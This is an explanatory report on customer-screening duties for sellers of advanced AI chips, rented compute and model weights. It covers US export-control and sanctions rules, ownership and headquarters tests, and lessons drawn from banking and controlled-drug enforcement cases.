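# Know-your-customer and counterparty duties for sales of frontier compute, chips and model weights

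## What is sold, who sells it and what the law can demand

A know-your-customer (KYC) duty requires a business to establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the goods or service for, both before and during the dealing. Banks have had such duties for decades, and sellers of advanced AI chips came under comparable ones more recently. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) greatly widened its licensing rules for these chips, as the law firm Morrison Foerster recounts in *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. In November 2026 BIS extended the rules to data centres that rent out the chips' computing power to Chinese companies. BIS gives a military reason, and its November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), lists weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the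 uses that models trained on such computing power could support.

These duties fall on the seller and concern its counterparty, the person or company that buys chips, rents computing power or licenses a model. What a seller can do about a counterparty depends a good deal on what the seller has handed over.

### Four things for sale

A chip such as Nvidia's H100 usually reaches the buyer in a server, typically with seven others. After delivery the buyer owns and holds the machine, and can move it, resell it or rent it out. Until recently the seller had no routine way of knowing whether the buyer had done any of these. Nvidia now has a partial way to check. In late November 2026 it announced that some overseas cloud companies must run Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies which chips they have and where, and that its staff will visit customers' sites after delivery. The tool covers more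 than 100,000 processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for customers who fail to comply.

The Chip Security Act, which the US Senate was considering in November 2026, would require a means of locating advanced chips, whether by inspection, by sworn statement or by a signal that the chip sends when it connects. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) points out that the bill would not let anyone switch off a chip found in the wrong place. One of its sponsors, Representative Bill Foster, plans a stricter bill that would require each advanced processor to verify a licence before connecting. Until a control of that kind exists, a seller that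 finds its chips with a prohibited user can do little more than report the matter and refuse further business.

When a customer rents computing power, the hardware stays where it is. The customer uses the chips over a network for a period and keeps only the results, which can include something as valuable as a trained model. The provider can cut off access at any moment, but it is less clear what the provider can see. A company that asked BIS for advice in 2008 said that a cloud provider cannot see the application a customer runs, and BIS (2009) recorded this in its reply. Morrison Foerster advises providers to log who used a system, when and from where. Such logs would identify the account and its location, but would not reveal that the account holder was working for somebody else.

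This trade grew large because Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips but apparently could rent time on them in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips while such rentals appeared lawful, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, stored as files. A developer that licenses them gives the licensee a copy and keeps its own. The licensee can then run the model on any suitable hardware, retrain it and make further copies, and the developer sees none of this unless the licensee reports it or the contract allows an audit. The contract may forbid passing the files on, but the developer can enforce that clause only if it discovers a breach, and a court order against the licensee does not retrieve a copy that a third party already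 has.

With hosted access, the weights never leave the provider. The customer sends requests over a network and receives only the answers. The provider can log every request and close the account, so a seller keeps more control over hosted access than over any of the other three goods. Its weak point is identity, because the person using an account may not be the person who signed up.

Export law developed around shipments, so it fits this range of goods awkwardly. It controls chips most firmly, which pass out of the seller's control on delivery, and for years it had little control over the two services that a provider can stop at will. BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing capacity was generally outside its rules, because the provider ships no commodity, software or technology to the user. Five years later a company asked whether the same held for an online store whose customers use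 programs in the cloud without downloading them, and BIS kept to its position. According to Morgan Lewis's *Exporting the Cloud* (2014), purely cloud-based services were generally free of export restrictions, though a provider that also sent the customer controlled software or technical data could still need a licence. The November 2026 rule is a large exception to that advice, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the statutory power to make all of it.

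### From the chip designer to the end user

Nvidia designs its chips, a foundry makes the silicon, and an outsourced semiconductor assembly and test (OSAT) company packages and tests it. A server maker builds the chips into servers. Distributors sell the servers, freight forwarders ship them, and a data-centre operator installs them and either uses them or rents them out. The tenant may use them to do work for its own customers.

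The customer a foundry must check is the chip's designer. A Chinese company that cannot buy an advanced chip might design one and order it from a factory abroad, so in January 2025 BIS set separate checks for foundries and packagers in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). These companies start from the presumption that an advanced logic chip is controlled. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the November 2026 rule gives them fewer ways to rebut that presumption when the designer is neither "approved" nor "authorized".

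Sellers know less about buyers further down the chain, because each company deals with the next one and has only its word for who comes after. US prosecutors allege that four people exploited this through Janford Realtor, a Florida company with no legitimate role in the chip industry. The prosecutors say the company ordered AI chips and produced fake contracts naming end users in Malaysia and Thailand, while the goods went to China. In another case, the prosecutors' complaint describes shipping papers that listed freight forwarders as the final recipients. Banks sometimes see what the sellers miss, such as a payment from a company that isn't on the shipping papers. The data-centre operator usually knows the most about the tenant, because it has a contract with the tenant and can ask it questions. But in many of the cases that worry Washington, the operator is a foreign company that took no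 part in the original export.

### Export control and sanctions in plain terms

Two branches of US law apply to these sales. The first, export control, mainly covers items. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers it under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), chiefly through licences, which permit a seller to send a particular item to a particular recipient. Whether a seller needs a licence depends on the item's classification, destination country, end user and end use. BIS also keeps an Entity List of parties who may not receive controlled US items without a licence, wherever they are.

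The EAR cover more than goods leaving the United States. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), an export is a shipment or transmission out of the country in any manner, including a file sent over the internet. Goods that pass through a country count as exports to their destination. Under BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport* (2016), a re-export is a shipment or transmission of a controlled item from one foreign country to another. In-country transfers matter most for data centres. BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016) defines these as changes of end use or end user within one foreign country, and they may need their own licence even if nobody moves the machine. BIS has penalised companies over such transfers. In January 2026 it settled for $1.5 million with a European company whose Chinese subsidiary had passed chip-making items to a foundry on the Entity List, also in China.

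US jurisdiction also extends to items that have never been in the United States. Under more than a dozen "foreign direct product" rules, certain items made abroad with US technology are controlled, according to Morgan Lewis's *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). The firm also warns data centres that the controls can apply throughout a chip's life, including its storage and disposal.

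A company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States has made a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, even though nothing has crossed a border. *Deemed Export*, a guide from the US accelerator laboratory SLAC, gives the examples of letting someone read a specification, explaining it in conversation and giving hands-on training. A chip designer that shows controlled drawings to a foreign engineer in California may therefore need a licence. The definition does not cover object code, the form of a program that a machine executes.

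Financial sanctions apply mainly to people and companies, which the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) names on lists. Its strictest measure is blocking. According to OFAC, a US person who holds property in which a blocked party has an interest must freeze it and report it within ten business days, and nobody subject to US law may transfer it or deal in it without a licence. "Property" includes goods, contracts and intangible assets, which is broad enough to cover a server, a lease of computing power or a licence to use a model. Blocking does not change who owns the property. In OFAC's example, a shipping company that finds a blocked person has an interest in a package must keep it and may not send it back. A company on the Entity List, by contrast, cannot obtain controlled items without a licence, but the listing does not freeze what it already owns.

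OFAC issues general licences, which anyone who meets the conditions may use, and specific licences, which it grants on application. US citizens and residents must comply wherever they are, as must everyone in the United States and US companies, including their foreign branches. Foreigners have a narrower duty not to cause a US person to break the rules, but this duty is still important for an overseas data centre.

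On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "Artificial Intelligence". According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, the order covers the same technologies as the existing statutory definition of AI and leaves older regulations unchanged. The "advanced SI semiconductors" in BIS's November rule are therefore AI chips.

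### Four demands that people run together

People who call for "KYC for compute" may have any of four things in mind, and a legislature could enact each without the others.

The mildest legal duty is to find out who the buyer is. A seller that asks the right questions, checks the answers and keeps the records has met this duty even if the buyer later turns out to have lied.

A seller can have a duty to refuse some buyers without having a duty to ask about them. In its 2009 opinion, BIS told cloud providers that they did not have to inquire about a customer's nationality, but that they needed a licence if they knew their service would directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work. Similarly, OFAC's rules prohibit dealing with blocked persons, but OFAC "strongly encourages", and does not require, the diligence by which a company would discover that it was dealing with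 one.

The law can also demand that the seller pay if the goods reach a barred party. According to Morgan Lewis, some US export rules, including the ban on unlicensed dealings with Entity List parties, impose liability whatever the seller knew, while others depend on knowledge. In July 2025 a US supplier of chip-design software agreed to a $95 million administrative penalty and $45 million in forfeitures over exports to a Chinese entity on the list. Such penalties punish and deter, but they do not by themselves recover what the buyer received.

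The last demand is to treat the sale as void from the start, so that the buyer never legally became the owner. Some wartime and sanctions laws provide for this. Blocking is different because it leaves title with the blocked person and forbids the use of the property. A penalty doesn't necessarily void the sale either, since a state can fine an exporter for a sale that still made the buyer the owner. Unlike a fine on the original seller, voiding the sale can also hurt people who did nothing wrong, such as a bank that lent money against the chips or a company that bought them second-hand.

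### A data centre in Singapore

In a hypothetical case, a data-centre operator in Singapore has bought 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips through a distributor. It rents 500 of them to a firm whose ultimate parent is in China, and another 300 to a Malaysian firm that uses them to train models for a different Chinese company. The operator also wants to license the weights of a frontier model and run it on its own machines.

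The first tenant is a restricted-country company, meaning one with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under US arms embargo (BIS's Country Group D:5, which includes China). In *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), BIS confirmed that exports of advanced chips to such companies need a licence even when the companies are located elsewhere. The Malaysian firm's client is a restricted-country company, though the firm itself is not. In *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), Jones Day interprets the November rule as covering remote access used to train models for such a client.

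BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), roughly its operations per second in trillions multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. The rule requires a licence above 12 million TPP supplied to restricted-country companies. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats a TechCrunch estimate that this equals about 750 H100s. The first tenancy comes to 8 million TPP and the second to 4.8 million, so the operator exceeds the threshold, with a total of 12.8 million, only if the Malaysian firm's 300 chips count.

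The operator can probably find the first tenant's parent company in a company register. It has to ask the Malaysian firm whom it works for, and the firm may decline to answer or answer falsely. The distributor knows of neither tenant unless the operator tells it, and Nvidia is one step further up the supply chain. If Nvidia's tracking tool is running on the machines, it will correctly show that all 2,000 chips are in Singapore.

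Unlike the chip seller, the model developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell the operator hosted access, which it can withdraw. If it hands over the weights instead, the operator could let either tenant use the model without the developer's knowledge.

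## Which customers are barred: lists, headquarters and ownership

The first tenant of the Singapore data centre is barred because its parent is headquartered in China, even though the tenant itself is on no list. US law uses three tests to decide which customers are barred. The first is whether a government has named the customer on a list, which makes it a designated party. The second, the headquarters test, covers restricted-country companies such as this tenant. The third, the ownership test, extends a listing to unlisted companies that the listed party owns. Under export law, a seller can apply for a licence to supply a barred customer, but BIS will often refuse it.

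### Getting on a list and off it

The End-User Review Committee, made up of officials from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury, decides who goes on the Entity List. Under section 744.11 of the EAR, it needs reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that a party has been involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved, which is a far lower standard than criminal proof. The committee can add a party by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

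A listed party can ask the committee in writing to remove it, but has no further appeal within the Commerce Department. Court review is also limited, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS from the statute companies ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, sued over its listing for alleged forced labour. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the listing because the company had not shown that Commerce had clearly exceeded its powers.

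OFAC designates parties mostly under presidential orders, each of which sets its own grounds, such as supporting a weapons programme or acting for someone already designated. A designated party may petition OFAC for removal, arguing that the grounds were wrong or no longer apply, and may offer to change its ownership or management. It can also sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, though judges defer heavily to OFAC and may consider classified evidence that the party never sees.

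Historically, an Entity List entry did not cover a listed company's legally separate subsidiaries, as National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains. BIS had to name each company it wanted to cover. In October 2023, it listed two Chinese developers of advanced computing chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, according to BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023). Some listed companies got around the list by forming new affiliates and trading through them, according to Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026).

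### OFAC's 50 percent rule

OFAC dealt with this problem much earlier, announcing in 2008 that a company is blocked if a blocked party owns half or more of it. Under OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014), the stakes of several blocked owners are also added together, whether held directly or through other companies.

If two designated people own 30 and 25 percent of a data-centre company, the company is blocked because together they hold 55 percent, even though neither has a majority. Before August 2014 it would not have been blocked, because OFAC had informally advised that such stakes should not be combined, according to White & Case's *OFAC Issues Revised Guidance*. The company is blocked even if OFAC designated the two owners under different sanctions programmes, as the Association of Certified Sanctions Specialists notes.

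OFAC applies its 50 percent ownership test at each link in a chain of companies, so a company can be blocked even when a blocked person's economic share of it is well below half. In OFAC's example, a blocked person owns 50 percent of Company A, which owns 50 percent of Company B. A is blocked because the blocked person owns half of it, and B is blocked because A owns half of B. If B owned half of Company C, C would be blocked too, although the blocked person's economic share of C would be only 12.5 percent.

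The association repeats another of OFAC's examples, in which a blocked person owns 25 percent of each of two companies, and each of those owns half of a third. The third company is not blocked. The blocked person's economic share in it is 25 percent, as it was in Company B, but neither company in the middle is blocked, so their stakes do not count. Cleary Gottlieb's *OFAC Issues New Guidance on Entities Owned by Blocked Persons* confirms that such stakes are left out of the calculation. A seller therefore has to start at the top of the chain, decide whether each company is blocked, and add up only the blocked owners' stakes at the next level, rather than multiply percentages down the chain.

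According to JD Supra's *OFAC Issues New Guidance Regarding Status of Entities*, property that is already blocked stays blocked even if the designated owners sell shares and their stake falls below half, unless OFAC authorises its release or takes the owner off the list.

### The Affiliates Rule and its suspension

BIS adopted a similar test on 29 September 2025. Its Affiliates Rule extends Entity List restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties own 50 percent or more, again counting their stakes together. It does the same for parties on BIS's Military End-User List and parties that OFAC has designated under certain programmes. BIS wanted to stop restricted parties from operating through "legally distinct" affiliates, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026).

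The Affiliates Rule is milder than OFAC's rule because it does not freeze a company's property. US companies are exempt even when a listed party owns them. If a company's listed owners face different restrictions, the strictest generally applies, whatever the size of that owner's stake. The rule also covers foreign branches. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* gives BIS's example of a listed Chinese company's sales office in Malaysia. Previously, the licence requirement applied to that office only if BIS listed it too or the exporter had information that the goods were for the Chinese company.

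The rule was in force for six weeks. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, as part of a trade truce in which China suspended export restrictions on rare earth minerals. On 9 November 2026 BIS extended the suspension through 10 January 2027, again to match the truce. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) stresses that BIS has neither withdrawn nor substantively revised the rule, so it will take effect again after that date unless BIS acts. OFAC's 50 percent rule has applied throughout.

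The suspension of the Affiliates Rule leaves a smaller gap for advanced AI chips than for other goods. A foreign subsidiary wholly owned by a listed Chinese company has a Chinese ultimate parent, so the headquarters test already covers it. The Affiliates Rule would matter more for a Malaysian joint venture in which two listed Chinese companies held 30 and 20 percent, because the venture might have no single parent. It would also matter for subsidiaries whose listed parents are based outside the restricted countries, and for less advanced items that the headquarters test for chips does not cover.

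### The headquarters test

BIS introduced this test in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Its 2022 restrictions covered advanced chips bound for China and Macau, but Chinese companies could still buy them for data centres elsewhere. BIS was concerned that these companies would set up cloud services abroad and keep training AI models there. From 17 November 2023, it therefore required a licence to supply advanced chips to a restricted-country company anywhere outside the United States. In countries outside the existing licensing zone, the requirement applied if the exporter had "knowledge" of the company's status at the time. BIS did not have to find that the company had done anything wrong.

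BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for “Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items”* (2023) put the number of restricted countries at 22, including China. For sales to some countries not under an arms embargo, BIS presumed that it would approve a licence, but it presumed that it would refuse one if the recipient was a restricted-country company.

In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips, moved the headquarters test for the most powerful chips to another section of the EAR. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the scheme's new requirements. According to Crowell & Moring, this left it unclear whether the headquarters test had lapsed too. On 31 May 2026 BIS said that it was still enforcing the test, because the test predated the Diffusion Rule. A seller that had supplied advanced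 chips to a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary in the meantime had therefore needed a licence.

BIS said this guidance did not require legitimate data-centre operators to stop using chips they already had, until further notice. It also referred companies to its procedure for voluntarily disclosing violations. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* takes that reference as a possible sign that BIS expects exporters to review their past sales.

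In November 2026 BIS announced a broader reading of the same test. The regulation covers chips supplied "for an entity" with a restricted headquarters or parent, and BIS maintains that this phrase was never limited to the final recipient or end user. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS applies it to chips that such a company buys directly or indirectly, and to data centres where the company is the main remote user, with more than half of the total computing power. BIS advised companies that had violated the requirement to disclose the violations.

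BIS has a reasonable case on purchasers, because its 2023 rule already listed them, along with intermediate recipients, among the parties whose headquarters could bring a foreign-made chip under US control. Its case on remote users is weaker. In the same 2023 package, BIS asked for public comment on the risks of rented computing power, which suggests it had not yet decided how to treat those users.

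The Singapore operator's first tenant rents 500 of 2,000 chips. If it rented 1,001, more than half, BIS would treat chips supplied to the data centre as being for a Chinese company, even though the operator has no Chinese owner. This threshold is separate from the 12 million TPP limit in the new data-centre control, which a tenant can exceed while using a small fraction of a large site.

### Hard cases

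If a blocked person owns 49 percent of a company and no other blocked person owns any of it, the company is not blocked. Another blocked owner with 1 percent would bring the total to 50 percent and block the company, so the seller needs to know who holds the rest. OFAC advises caution with companies in which blocked persons hold large minority stakes, and warns that it may designate those companies later. Under the Affiliates Rule, a seller that knew of a listed owner but could not establish whether listed parties held at least half of the company would face a red flag, and would have to resolve the doubt, obtain a licence or confirm that an exception applied.

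The headquarters test sets no ownership threshold. If a Chinese company held 49 percent of a business and thousands of small investors held the rest, the Chinese company might well control the business, and a seller could not safely rule it out as the "ultimate parent". Holland & Knight think BIS's November rule suggests that control counts as well as ownership.

A nominee holds shares in its own name for somebody else. The share register then shows an owner with no connection to any list, so the ownership calculation gives the wrong answer. A blocked person behind the nominee still has an interest in the property, because OFAC's definition includes indirect interests of any kind, but this is hard for the seller to discover. Jenner & Block's *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule* describes newer OFAC guidance on the warning signs, which include a transfer of property close to the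 date of designation and evasive answers about the blocked person's role. The guidance also urges caution over trusts. Torres Trade Law concludes that sellers must do more than check names and add up percentages. BIS similarly bars a seller from going ahead with an export if it has reason to know that the buyer is a front for a listed party's unauthorised purchases, whatever the buyer's formal ownership.

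BIS's 2023 answers to exporters use the phrase "headquartered in" without defining it. Suppose a Beijing company owned personally by its founders registers in Singapore and moves its chief executive there, but keeps most of its engineers in Beijing. Whether it has left China depends on whether the test is its registered address or where its staff work, and it has no Chinese parent company. The November 2026 rule makes such a move less useful for customers of data centres. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), BIS expects foreign data centres to check whether people located in a restricted country own or control their customers, which would include a founder who stayed in Beijing. But this is a duty to check, and BIS has not said that every company with such an owner is a restricted-country company.

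A blocked person may run a company through a management agreement or board seats while owning few or no shares. OFAC generally does not treat such a company as blocked, though a few programmes, such as the one on Cuba, have had wider tests. The seller still may not deal with the blocked person, and OFAC has confirmed that this rules out a contract that person signs on the company's behalf. The Affiliates Rule does not cover the company either, although BIS regards overlapping boards and similar ties as a red flag. BIS's new reading of "for an entity" goes further for chips, because a tenant can become the main user of a data centre by contract alone.

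### Why lists alone were not enough

A list gives the seller a name to search for and leaves the investigating to government officials. The listed party also knows that it is barred and has somebody to petition. But a listed company's owners can register a new company much faster than a committee can identify it and vote to list it. Tests based on ownership or headquarters cover the new company from the day it is formed. BIS's head, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, defended the Affiliates Rule as closing such loopholes, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *BIS's 50% Affiliates Rule* (2025).

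Ownership rules also make the seller responsible for investigating buyers. The US government's combined screening list would no longer be complete once the Affiliates Rule returned, and BIS has told exporters to check ownership separately. Ordinary customer checks may not be enough. If one listed party owns 30 percent of a buyer and another owns 20 percent, a seller that asks only about owners above 25 percent, the threshold often used in banking, will find the first but miss the second, and won't see that their combined share reaches half. Commercial databases can help, but their quality depends on the company registers and disclosures they draw from.

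Small exporters are likely to find this hardest. ArentFox Schiff ask how much checking BIS expects when nothing about a customer looks suspicious, and how BIS will decide a licence application if it can't establish the ownership percentages itself. An exporter in doubt may refuse the sale. One commenter on BIS's 2022 chip rules had already predicted that businesses without specialist staff would turn away lawful trade. BIS rejected the claim that only a few experts could understand those rules, but it simplified parts of them and added guidance.

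The ownership test is still the better safeguard against renaming, and for chips the headquarters test covers much of the gap left while the Affiliates Rule is suspended. Neither test replaces the lists. The ownership test can't be applied until a government names the owner, and a smuggling company with local shareholders and a local head office passes both tests until officials list it or a seller discovers whom it is buying for.

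## Customer checks in banking and controlled drugs, and how well they work

Since 2018 US banks have had to ask who owns and runs a corporate customer, a check that might expose a smuggling company of this kind. Wholesalers of addictive medicines have an older duty that concerns what a customer orders more than who owns the customer. Both duties have long enforcement records, and researchers have tested the banking rules by posing as suspicious clients.

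### What a bank must do

The Bank Secrecy Act, which dates from 1970, requires banks to run anti-money-laundering programmes. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, enforces it. The current regulations, in eCFR's *Subpart B—Programs*, generally require a bank to obtain a customer's name, address and identification number before it opens an account. A company must give a physical location, such as its principal place of business.

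The bank must then verify the customer's identity within a reasonable time, well enough to form a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is. It can use documents, such as articles of incorporation or a business licence, or other means, such as a public database or references from other banks. Its written procedures must cover when it will refuse an account, what a customer may do while the checks continue, and when it will close an account because it can't verify the customer's identity. The procedures must also include checking customers against government lists of suspected terrorists.

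For a company, the bank must also identify every individual who directly or indirectly owns at least 25 percent of the equity, and one individual with significant responsibility for running the business. At most four people can own that much, so the bank must identify between one and five people, according to the federal examiners' manual, FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*. If five partners own 20 percent each, the bank need only identify one person who runs the company.

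The bank has to verify these people's identities, but it doesn't have to prove that they own the company. FinCEN draws this distinction, according to National Law Review. Under eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers*, the bank may rely on what the customer says about ownership unless it knows of facts that would reasonably cast doubt on it. A nominee with a genuine passport can therefore pass the check.

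The bank may also have no official record to check the customer's answer against. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to make companies report their owners to FinCEN, but the Treasury has since exempted US companies, as Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* explains. The final rule took effect in August 2026. Foreign companies that register to do business in the United States must still report their non-US owners, unless another exemption applies.

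A bank that finances the purchase or lease of equipment, and pays the vendor or lessor directly, is exempt from identifying the borrower's beneficial owners. The exemption doesn't apply if the borrower can pay third parties through the account or if a cash refund is possible. A bank could therefore finance a new company's AI servers without having to identify the company's owners under this rule. It would still have to identify the company itself and comply with sanctions, and it can be liable for a sanctions violation even if it didn't know that an owner was blocked.

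The bank must also understand what the account is for, so that it can tell when payments do not fit. Legal 500's *AML Compliance Failures* (2026) describes a hypothetical domestic equipment distributor that starts receiving money from unrelated companies overseas and quickly passes it to recipients with no connection to its business. The distributor's stated business no longer explains the payments, so the bank should find out what has changed, even if the incorporation papers are still valid.

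If the bank detects facts that may call for a suspicious activity report, it generally has 30 days to file one with FinCEN, or up to 60 if it has not identified a suspect. The bank needs grounds for suspicion but does not need proof of a crime. It must not tell the customer about the report, and filing one does not by itself require the bank to stop the payment.

### Fewer repeat checks

FinCEN's 2016 rule required a bank to identify a company's owners every time the company opened an account, even if it opened several on the same day. On 13 February 2026, FinCEN's *Exceptive Relief from Requirement to Identify and Verify Beneficial Owners* relaxed this rule. A bank now has to check the owners only when the company opens its first account, when the bank learns of facts that cast doubt on the earlier information, or when the bank's own risk procedures call for a new check. FinCEN accepted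 that repeat checks might reveal something useful, but considered them increasingly inconsistent with focusing effort on the greatest risks.

The American Bankers Association had long asked for the change. Its president said that US banks open 140 to 160 million accounts a year, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN eases beneficial ownership reporting requirements* (2026). That figure overstates the burden, because the ownership rule applies only to companies and similar entities. FinCEN originally estimated that the rule covered about 8 million new accounts a year, according to Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026).

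On 17 November 2026 FinCEN proposed to make the relief permanent. The proposal would also let banks obtain ownership information from third parties, provided the customer certifies that it is accurate. It would bar banks from accepting an individual taxpayer identification number for a beneficial owner, and would expressly allow them to ask about immigration status where other signs of risk justified it. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) calls the last two changes the more politically controversial ones. The 2016 rule, as relaxed in February, remains in force, and FinCEN is taking comments on the proposal until 19 January 2027.

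FinCEN has also asked whether banks should look for reasons to doubt the "reliability" of old information or its "continuing accuracy". A company may name its owners truthfully when it opens an account and sell most of its shares a year later. A provider that checked ownership only at the start of a long lease of computing power would miss such a change.

### The UBS penalty

In August 2026 FinCEN imposed a $125 million penalty on UBS Financial Services, its largest ever against a securities broker for breaches of the Bank Secrecy Act. Brokers must check their customers much as banks do. UBS had written procedures, a risk rating for each customer and software for monitoring payments. It had already paid a $14.5 million penalty in 2018, partly for failing to monitor wire transfers in foreign currency, and had told FinCEN that it expected to have a new monitoring system by mid-2019.

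The new system did not arrive until March 2021. According to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), UBS failed to properly monitor more than 61,500 foreign-currency transfers, worth over $10.5 billion, in the years after the first penalty. Until 2021, it relied on a report for one type of account that staff compiled by hand from four systems in a dozen steps. They ran the report at most once a quarter, and for about two years a coding error made it undercount the transfers.

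The new software then drew on an incomplete data feed. UBS examined a one-month sample and found that more than 5 percent of the transfers had never reached the software and that roughly another 12 percent lacked some information about the other party. In one case, the software stopped receiving transfers labeled "FX RECEIVED" after the payments team shortened the label to "FX RCVD".

UBS's customer ratings were also out of date. It had rated one client, a professor at a US institution, as low-risk. In 2013 he moved to Russia to join a government-supported technical university. UBS did not periodically review low-risk customers, so nobody revisited his rating. Over the next eight years he received more than $2 million from a Russian account and gave UBS a Russian telephone number. Two of the transfers set off alerts, but staff closed both after finding public reports of his job in Russia,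 when they should have realized from those reports that his file was wrong. UBS noticed the change only in 2022, when it reviewed its Russian business.

FinCEN warned other firms against "papering" apparent risks, meaning writing down a reason for dismissing a risk without properly assessing it. FinCEN also said that UBS had not disclosed its continuing failures, and that the agency learned of them only through an investigation that followed a regulatory examination. UBS had most of what the law requires on paper, but only outsiders who could question the firm and look at its data established that the monitoring didn't work.

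The Treasury may receive as little as $62 million of the $125 million penalty. FinCEN is crediting $48 million that UBS owes to other regulators and will waive up to $15 million for the cost of reviews, according to Miller & Chevalier's *FinCEN Imposes $125 Million Civil Penalty Against UBSFS*. UBS's parent group had revenue of about $49.6 billion in 2025. The reviews may matter more than the money, because UBS must have outsiders search for suspicious transactions that it missed and test whether its programme now works.

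### Suspicious orders of controlled drugs

Under the Controlled Substances Act, every manufacturer, wholesaler and pharmacy that handles drugs such as oxycodone must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). A wholesaler must run a system to detect suspicious orders and must report them to the DEA. Congress wrote these duties into statute in 2018. Under the DEA's regulation, suspicious orders include those of unusual size or frequency and those that depart substantially from a normal pattern.

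The wholesaler must also stop a suspicious order unless it first investigates and dispels the suspicion, which makes this duty stricter than a bank's duty to report. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld this requirement in *Masters Pharmaceutical v. DEA* (2017).

Masters, an Ohio wholesaler, settled with the DEA in 2009 over earlier sales and then installed a computer program that held unusual orders for review. Staff were supposed to ask the pharmacy for an explanation, check it, and report the order if doubts remained. The DEA found that they often released orders without a proper inquiry. They sometimes reduced or deleted an order so the program would no longer hold it, and did not report it. The DEA revoked the company's registration.

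Masters argued that the DEA had invented new duties during the case. The court disagreed and held that a single feature, such as unusual size, is enough to make an order suspicious. Because Masters had built its program around the regulation's criteria, the fact that the program held an order was strong evidence that the order was suspicious, and the company had to report it unless it could explain it. A company that installs a warning system therefore takes on some risk, because regulators can later use its alerts to prove that it ignored warnings.

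Larger wholesalers failed on a greater scale. In January 2017 the Justice Department announced that McKesson, one of the biggest, would pay $150 million. In Colorado the company had processed more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs over about five years and reported 16 of them as suspicious. McKesson had already paid $13.25 million in 2008 over similar failures but, like UBS, had not fixed the problem after its first penalty.

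The DEA shared the blame. It collects sales data on the most dangerous drugs from manufacturers and wholesalers, so it can add up what one pharmacy buys from several suppliers. Registration and reporting gave the government the means to intervene early, but for years it often didn't. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded in 2019 that the DEA had been slow to respond to the opioid crisis and had made too little use of its data and its strongest enforcement powers.

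### Experiments with false clients

Enforcement cases show how checks fail, but not how often, because regulators investigate only some firms. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman measured this directly in *Global Shell Games* (2012). Posing as consultants who wanted to set up a company anonymously, they sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries. International standards call for the owners of the companies these firms set up to be identifiable. The researchers varied the emails at random to compare how firms treated different kinds of customer.

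Of the firms that replied, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for no identity documents at all. Many firms never answered, and some of those may have been turning away a suspicious client, so the share of all firms willing to break the standard was lower. The researchers also stopped before buying a company, so some firms might have asked for more documents later.

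The comparisons between emails are more informative. Telling a firm about the international rules did not make it more likely to follow them, even when the email mentioned penalties. Offering to pay extra for confidentiality made firms much less likely to ask for certified documents. Firms were more cautious about emails that hinted at links to terrorism, replying less often and making fewer offers of an anonymous company.

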